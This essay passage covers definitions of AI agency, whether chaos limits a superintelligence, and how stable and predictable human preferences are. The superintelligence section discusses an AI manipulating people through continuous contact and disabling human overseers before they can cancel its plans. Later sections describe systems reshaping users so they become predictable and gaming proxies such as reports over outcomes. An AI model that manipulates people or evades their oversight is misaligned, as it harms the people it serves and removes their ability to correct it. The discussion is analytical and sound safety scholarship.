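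Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that can learn from repeated trials will start choosing left. Kenton and colleagues represent the mouse's rule for choosing a side, the slipperiness of the ice and the position of the cheese as separate variables in a causal model. Experimenters can then change one variable and check the others to find out which variable is a decision and what it is for.

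A thermostat fails this test. It responds to a cold night, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was too cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, an AI system that has finished training usually isn't an agent under this definition, but the training process is.

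MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this test gives only a yes or no answer, and that a researcher has to label by hand which variables are rules. They propose a graded measure instead. For a possible goal, let U(a) be how well action a is expected to serve it. An agent that pursues the goal with some degree of competence β should choose a with a probability proportional to

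e^(βU(a)).

This is the distribution that Jaynes's rule gives for a gas, with β in place of −1/kT and U in place of the energy. The researcher picks the β that best predicts the observed actions, and the score is how much better this prediction is than a random guess. A mouse that chooses between two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits per decision. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the goal. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system with respect to a goal it can't affect.

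A reliable thermostat would also get a high score, since the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C predicts exactly when it switches the heating on. The two definitions disagree about thermostats because MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts what a system does now, while Kenton and colleagues ask whether the goal would still predict the system's actions if those actions had different effects.

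Other definitions of agency depend on a system's internal workings. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), the test is whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about something hidden from it, however the machine was created. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't establish whether a system is an agent, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a thermostat is not an agent because it only compares the temperature with a set value, without assessing whether the difference matters.

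*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that no such test can be independent of the observer. It says an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. Whether a thermostat meets these conditions depends on the frame of reference the observer chooses. In the test by Kenton and colleagues, for example, including the designers changes the answer.

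Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that always finds the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and in a maze with only one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same behaviour. Adding bread can help an experimenter distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants any food, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test. Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the standard models assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become impractical.

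These problems matter less to a forecaster than to someone who wants to know exactly what a system is aiming at, because the forecaster only needs a goal that predicts well under the conditions likely to arise. The goals "any food" and "cheese" give equally good forecasts as long as cheese is the only food available. For the same reason, the forecaster can treat a thermostat as an agent on a cold night, but not after someone has replaced the heater.

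Researchers don't yet know how to derive an agent's goals or its model of the world from its low-level dynamics, even for a single cell. Wentworth observes in the AXRP interview that biologists talk about *E. coli* as if it models its surroundings and makes decisions, but their actual models are systems of chemical equations.

### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos would limit even a superintelligence's ability to make outcomes predictable. They define a superintelligence as a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could not forecast the detailed state of a chaotic system much further ahead than we can, because better measurements extend the forecast horizon only logarithmically. It could often predict the system's statistics, but not if they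 also change chaotically or depend on which of several stable regimes the system is in. They argue that extra intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to plan with.

AI Impacts applies this to stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long chain of events that ends in disaster. Such a plan would at some point depend on a chaotic process that no intelligence could predict. AI Impacts also discusses a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion that people using narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, since many things people do badly aren't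 inherently unpredictable.

Critics of Heninger and Johnson reply that the same reasoning would imply that people can't carry out long plans either, since they live in the same chaotic world. Yet people have travelled to the Moon by relying on the predictable parts of the world and correcting their course on the way. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. Heninger and Johnson don't attempt this, and they accept that AI could far surpass people at many tasks. Commenters on their essay add that an AI could be far more capable than humans without being omniscient, and that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

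The critics are right about plans that include feedback, because an agent that can keep observing and acting needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Speed can therefore partly make up for limited foresight. AI Impacts itself says an AI could play pinball better than a person by reacting faster. Heninger and Johnson's argument works best against plans that must run for a long time without correction, such as the one that starts with a tone of voice.

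Other agents are a more serious obstacle to such plans than chaos alone. One commenter points out that people with faster feedback can cancel an intervention even if they are less intelligent than whoever made it, unless the intervention disables them first. They can also base their decisions on random numbers that the AI can't predict or influence. These defences require people to notice what is happening and respond in time, which they may be unable to do against a much faster opponent.

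Heninger and Johnson argue that people would be harder to manipulate if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour unpredictable. Such unpredictability would make it hard to choose one sentence today that causes a particular decision next year. But human manipulators succeed without predicting anyone's exact thoughts, because they can watch how a person reacts and adjust what they say next. An AI that talks to someone every day could do the same. If it needs this constant contact to keep its influence, as one commenter suggests it might, some time away could be enough for the person to recover.

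## Human preferences: how stable they are and at what level

To predict people by their goals, a forecaster has to know what they prefer, which could mean a single choice, a stated preference, a lasting tolerance for risk, or a value held on reflection. Suppose a woman lights a cigarette after dinner and says in a survey the next day that she would like to smoke less. She has always been fairly willing to take risks, and when she thinks carefully about her life, she cares most about seeing her children grow up. These four kinds of preference can conflict, and some last much longer than others.

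### How retest noise limits a forecast

Psychologists usually measure stability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their position relative to the others, and 0 means the first answers don't help predict the second. A low correlation can mean that people changed or that the measure is noisy.

Suppose each answer is X = T + e, where T is the part that stays the same and e is random noise. The reliability r is the share of the variation between people that comes from T. If T hasn't changed and the noise is independent each time, the retest correlation equals r. A predictor Z that contains no information about the noise then satisfies

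corr(Z, X) = √r × corr(Z, T) ≤ √r.

If a measure correlates 0.5 with itself on retest, no predictor can be expected to correlate with it above √0.5, or about 0.71. This limit is higher than 0.5 because an ideal predictor matches the true score T exactly, whereas a retest adds its own noise. For two noisy measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between them is limited to √(r₁r₂). A predictor can exceed these limits only if it captures some of the "noise", for example by including the person's mood on the day of the test.

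Separating noise from real change requires retests at two or more intervals. *Personality over time* (2021) reports retest correlations for religious values of 0.75 after one year and 0.60 after 20. Let r be the retest correlation if people's values did not change, and c the correlation, without noise, between their values one year apart. If people change at a constant rate, then rc = 0.75 and rc²⁰ = 0.60, which gives c = 0.988 and r = 0.76. Without noise, the correlation would be about 0.99 after one year and 0.79 after 20, so almost all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation after one year is noise.

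### Choices that depend on the question

Some preferences change with the way someone asks about them. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of bets like the following:

- The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50.

Suppose a safe bet is worth $3.86 on average and a long shot is worth $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot when asked to price each bet separately. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were flawed, but in 1979 they found the same reversals when people played for real money.

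Random noise would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal is much rarer. Amos Tversky and colleagues later traced most reversals to the pricing question, which leads people to focus on the size of the prize and overprice the long shot. Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind.

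A constructed preference can still be predictable. A forecaster who knows about preference reversals can predict which bet most people will favour when asked each question. But the preference isn't a closed variable, because its future value depends on how someone asks the question as well as on the person.

Stated preferences have the same weakness. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real opinion on some political issues and make up an answer when surveyed. People can also give inconsistent answers about things they have thought about. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes experiments in which people answered questions about their life values twice within minutes, too soon for the values to have changed. Answers were more consistent when people picked the best and worst from a set than when they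 ranked the whole set.

### Risk tolerance as a lasting trait

Economists have often measured risk tolerance with tasks that involve real money, because they doubt that what people say about themselves matches what they do. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, compared such tasks with questionnaires. They gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin a day of tests that produced 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about attitudes, nine from tasks such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon that could burst, and eight from reports of real behaviour such as smoking and gambling. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the tests.

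The average retest correlation was 0.68 for the questionnaires, 0.65 for reported behaviour and 0.46 for the tasks. The questionnaires captured about as much variation between people as the tasks did, so their greater stability can't be explained just by everyone giving similar answers.

The tasks also correlated very weakly with the questionnaires (0.06 on average) and with one another (0.08). Given retest correlations of 0.46 for the tasks and 0.68 for the questionnaires, a task and a questionnaire could correlate up to about 0.56 despite the noise, so the two kinds of measure must capture mostly different things.

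Frey and colleagues then used a statistical model to extract a general factor of risk preference, which captured what many of the measures had in common. This factor had a retest correlation of 0.85, higher than nearly all the individual measures. Averaging out noise explains part of the improvement, but combining measures doesn't always help. A factor that combined several lottery tasks was not much more stable than the tasks themselves. The general factor explained hardly any of the variation in the tasks.

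The difference may arise partly because a question such as "Are you generally willing to take risks?" lets people draw on many remembered situations, so their answer is already a kind of average. A task records what they do in one unusual situation, where the instructions, the small stakes and their skill with numbers also matter. Frey and colleagues offer evidence from impulsivity, a related trait, against the possibility that people simply have a stable but inaccurate picture of themselves. People's self-descriptions correlated about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while tasks correlated only about 0.1 with those descriptions.

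A much larger analysis supports the difference in stability. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. It estimated reliability separately from real change and found average reliabilities of 0.61 for attitudes, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for tasks. By the square-root rule, no predictor can be expected to correlate above 0.5 with a typical task.

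Behaviour in daily life can be far more stable than behaviour in a task. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any kind of behaviour in the analysis. Nicotine addiction and daily routine lead smokers to make the same choice every day.

Different kinds of measure again correlated with one another at only about 0.1 or less, and differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore question whether risk preference is a single thing. A forecaster should choose the measure closest to the behaviour being forecast. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* makes the same distinction, with separate questions about how attracted people are to risks and how often they take them.

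### Values over a decade

Psychologists use "values" to mean broad aims such as security, achievement or caring for others. The most common model, by Shalom Schwartz, arranges ten of them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, someone who gives more weight to stimulation will usually give less to tradition.

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. People's scores on a typical value correlated at 0.53 between successive surveys, one to three years apart, and at 0.44 over the full 12 years. The correlation fell so little over the longer period that most of the instability must be noise. Applying the method from *Personality over time*, with two years as the typical gap between surveys, gives a reliability of about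 0.55 and a noise-free correlation of about 0.80 over 12 years.

Other studies found similar results, although the correlations vary with the questionnaire and the participants' ages. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. The average correlation was 0.69 between the first two surveys and 0.77 between the last two. In the German panel described in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the correlations were about 0.5 when participants were young and mostly higher by their forties. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australians for two years and found that the values people considered more important also tended to be more stable, but found no such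 pattern for personality traits.

These correlations compare people with one another, but researchers can also measure whether each person keeps the same order of priorities. In the Dutch study, the correlation between a person's ordering in 2008 and in 2020 averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.48 for millennials, the youngest group, to 0.64 for baby boomers. Part of this correlation comes from priorities most people share, since nearly everyone ranks kindness above power. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) separates out this shared part. Over four years, teenagers' value profiles had an average stability of 0.66, but only 0.45 for the part that distinguished each teenager from the typical one.

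High correlations also don't rule out change, because a whole group can move together. If everyone came to value security a little more, their relative positions would stay the same. In the Dutch study, the youngest adults changed most. For example, stimulation and power became less important to them, while security became more important.

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies of value change. Programmes designed to change people's values shifted caring values, such as benevolence, by about half a standard deviation. Values changed by an average of 0.31 standard deviations after a period of education, but by 0.37 in studies that measured only the passing of time, so the first figure doesn't show that education had any effect. Results varied greatly between studies. All the reported averages were positive, even for opposite values such as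 openness and tradition. If the analysis ignored the direction of each change, noise alone would produce some apparent change.

Values are thus slow variables, like the quasi-integrals of the planets. It isn't clear why they change slowly. People may hold on to values that are part of their identity, and they tend to choose friends and work that suit their existing values, which would reinforce those values. Values may also stabilize more specific opinions. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) reports that values seem to influence attitudes, such as those toward marriage and income equality, more than attitudes influence values, though both effects are small.

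A questionnaire records how important people say something is, usually in a few seconds, so it does not quite measure the values they hold on reflection. Nobody knows the retest correlation for what people would conclude after thinking carefully with full information.

### Predicting individual people

Stable traits don't guarantee predictable lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15 and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables.

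The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship (a correlation of about 0.45), and about 5% for the other four outcomes. A model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best machine-learning models. The teams' predictions also resembled one another more than they resembled the outcomes, so a better method would probably not have helped much with these data. Some of the missing information concerned events after age nine, and some concerned things the surveys never asked about. An eviction depends on landlords, employers and courts as well as on what the family wants.

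Answers to survey questions are easier to predict. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They also completed surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model then received information about each participant and had to answer as that person would, without seeing their answers to the questions being tested. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

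The results below are from the 2026 revision of the study and cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closes between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
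| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% |

An earlier version of the study became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a percentage of people's own consistency, not of all answers. Guessing the most common answer scores 75% on that scale, so 85% sounds more impressive than it is. The table also shows that demographic facts such as age, race and party add almost nothing to that guess, while what people say about themselves adds much more. A large language model isn't essential, since a conventional statistical program that used demographics and other survey answers, and learned from other participants, got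 72.6% right.

A program can predict people's answers more often than people repeat them, for the same reason that the limit on a correlation is √r rather than r. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes-or-no question and gives it with probability q each time. Two answers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 79.5% when q is about 0.88. A program that always predicted the usual answer would be right about 88% of the time. Noise also does not explain all the remaining errors in the study. After Park and colleagues corrected for noise, their best unspecialised simulations still had correlations of only 0.74 with people's answers to rating-scale questions and 0.82 with their answers to yes-or-no questions. If noise were the only problem, both would be close to 1.

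The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with only demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 for people's own choices two weeks apart. The simulated players also came closer than real people do to simply maximising their earnings. This fits the evidence on risk, where people's accounts of themselves poorly predicted their behaviour in tasks.

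A program can do better on such tasks if it learns from experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model, Centaur, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the specialised models psychologists had built for that kind of task. But for each prediction, it was given what the person had already done in the experiment. Centaur is therefore useful for forecasting the next choice in a long series, but these results don't show that it could predict the same person's choices a year later.

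*Identity from the Outside* points out a similar limit in the study by Park and colleagues, which did not follow people over long periods. The interviews, surveys and first set of answers were all collected at about the same time, so the study shows how well a program can fill in what someone thinks now. A forecast of what the person will think in ten years would also have to allow for real change. None of these studies shows how much of the remaining error comes from neural noise and how much from facts that the researchers never collected.

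### The pointers problem

Even a perfect forecast of someone's choices may not reveal what they care about. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are about latent variables in people's models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which people can only infer from what they see and hear.

Wentworth treats a person as an ideal decision-maker who chooses the action a with the highest value of

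E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the latent variables, u(X) is how much the person values them, and E is an average over what the person thinks might be true. The person wants u itself to be high but can act only on the estimate. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy.

Suppose a man gives $50 a month to a charity that builds wells, because its reports show that the wells work. Someone who valued only the reports would make the same donations. A program that learned from his behaviour could predict every payment without learning whether he values working wells or good reports. The difference would matter if the program could write the reports, because it could then satisfy the goal it had learned even if the wells ran dry.

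Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices it only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead works only if they can foresee the consequences. Some actions may involve ideas missing from their model of the world, just as people in the Middle Ages had no concept of genetic engineering.

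People can also value things that their choices never affect, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. No amount of data on their behaviour can show how much they care about it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the task of inferring such values from a limited sample of behaviour. He proposes that an AI could infer some of a person's values from their other values. If someone wants a car only to visit her parents, for instance, an AI can infer that she would also welcome a better train service.

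To help people get what they actually value, an AI would have to find the variables in its own model that correspond to the ones in theirs. It would share their mistakes if it used their model, but their values might not be defined if it used only its own. Some human concepts have no counterpart. A person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and it isn't clear what an AI should do about this if there are no ghosts. Other concepts, such as trees, clearly do correspond to something, since even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The theorem on natural latents gives one condition under which variables can be translated between two models, but nobody has shown that most of the things people value meet it.

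Wentworth called this problem the main conceptual barrier to making AI do what people want. A possible reply is that people understand one another's values well enough without a theory of how their concepts correspond, and that an AI trained on human language may learn to do the same. This may work in familiar situations. But people usually check one another's understanding against a world they can both see, and that check weakens when an AI knows far more than the people it serves or controls what they see.

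### Whether predictable preferences are the right ones to serve

The preferences that are easiest to predict may not be the ones an AI should serve, because they may not be the ones that matter most to the person. Smoking was the most reliable behaviour in the analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, but according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American smokers want to quit. About half try in a given year, and fewer than one in ten succeed. An assistant that learned from a smoker's behaviour would accurately forecast what she would smoke and order more cigarettes, even if she wanted to quit.

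Some smokers will risk money on their stated wish to quit, which is evidence against the view that only their purchases show what they really prefer. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% signed up. People who received the offer were about three percentage points more likely than others to pass the test, and the difference remained after a year. But most smokers declined, so the experiment can't show how strongly they wanted to quit.

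The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between an addict who wants to be free of a craving and one who is content with it. They differ in what they want their own desires to be, but they may behave identically, so a forecaster can predict both equally well without knowing which is which. Someone who brushes their teeth every night is as predictable as a smoker and is usually glad of the habit.

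Values held on reflection have a better claim to guide an AI, but they are harder to measure and they also change. If the Dutch figures are typical, a record of someone's values made today would still be a fairly good guide in 12 years. It would be less accurate for a young adult, and an assistant that relied on it could end up serving values they no longer hold, so it would have to keep asking what they value. A change in values is also not always a mistake to correct. A student who comes to care about justice after learning some history may think her new values are better than her old ones.

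The case for having an AI serve whichever preferences are predictable is weakest when the AI can influence the person. Suppose a viewer chooses comedies 60% of the time and thrillers otherwise. If the choices follow no other pattern, the best possible forecast is right 60% of the time. If a recommendation system keeps promoting comedies until the viewer chooses them 95% of the time, its forecasts will be right 95% of the time. Its accuracy has improved because the viewer has changed, not because it has a better model of the viewer. Feedback has made the choices predictable, as a thermostat does with room temperature, but the viewer didn't set the target.

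The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that systems trained to maximise clicks have an incentive to make their users more predictable, because it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. This doesn't require any intent on the system's part, since training reinforces whatever raises the number of clicks, including changes in the users. The system also doesn't need to forecast people's behaviour far ahead, because it can keep measuring their reactions and adjusting.

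Evidence on how much existing systems change people is mixed. Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. After three months, the users had seen quite different content, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Conversation can have a larger effect. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people talk to an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

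In that experiment the AI relied mostly on accurate evidence, so many participants might approve of the change. An AI could use the same skill to make people easier to satisfy, and we could not tell which it had done from the accuracy of its forecasts. One safeguard is to compare people's choices with those of similar people the system has not influenced. Another is to ask people later whether they are glad they changed, but a system that can change their choices may also be able to change their answer.
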